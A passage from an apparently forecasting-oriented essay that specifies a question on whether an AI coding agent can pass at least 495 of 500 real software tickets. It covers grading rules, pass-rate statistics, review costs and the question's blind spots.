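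7. If the merged change fails this review, the ticket is faulty and the grader replaces it, whatever the AI's result. If more than 50 tickets are faulty, the question is void.
8. The grader has no financial ties to any AI company. It chooses the system after a trial run on spare tickets, and publishes the results by 30 June 2028. The answer is yes if at least 495 of the 500 tickets pass.

The sixth rule is stricter about rejections than ordinary code review because the maintainers in METR's study often rejected changes written by humans that their own projects had merged.

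With 500 tickets, a system whose true success rate is 98 percent has about a 7 percent chance of passing, while one at 99.5 percent has a 96 percent chance. A system at exactly 99 percent could pass or fail.

This would be expensive but possible. If the tickets had the same mix of lengths as the earlier 1,000-ticket example, the average ticket in the sample would take a person 27 hours. If each review took a tenth of that time, reviewing would take about 8,200 hours, or four work-years, and cost roughly $820,000. The AI could cost up to another $1.4 million. A 95 percent version could use 100 tickets and cost about a fifth as much.

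The rewritten question still leaves out work that never became a ticket, including most decisions about what to build. Because it tests each ticket separately, it also can't show whether the code would still be easy to change after an agent had worked on it for a year. The ban on interventions may be unfair to the AI, since human engineers routinely ask their colleagues questions. But the selection of tickets may favor the AI, because organizations that volunteer probably write clearer tickets than most, and removing faulty tickets may remove some of the vaguest work.

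The hours could also be unreliable. By late 2027, many engineers may not have worked without AI in two years, so they would be guessing how long a task used to take.

A yes would also be about capability, not use, so the bank might still keep the agent away from its payment software.
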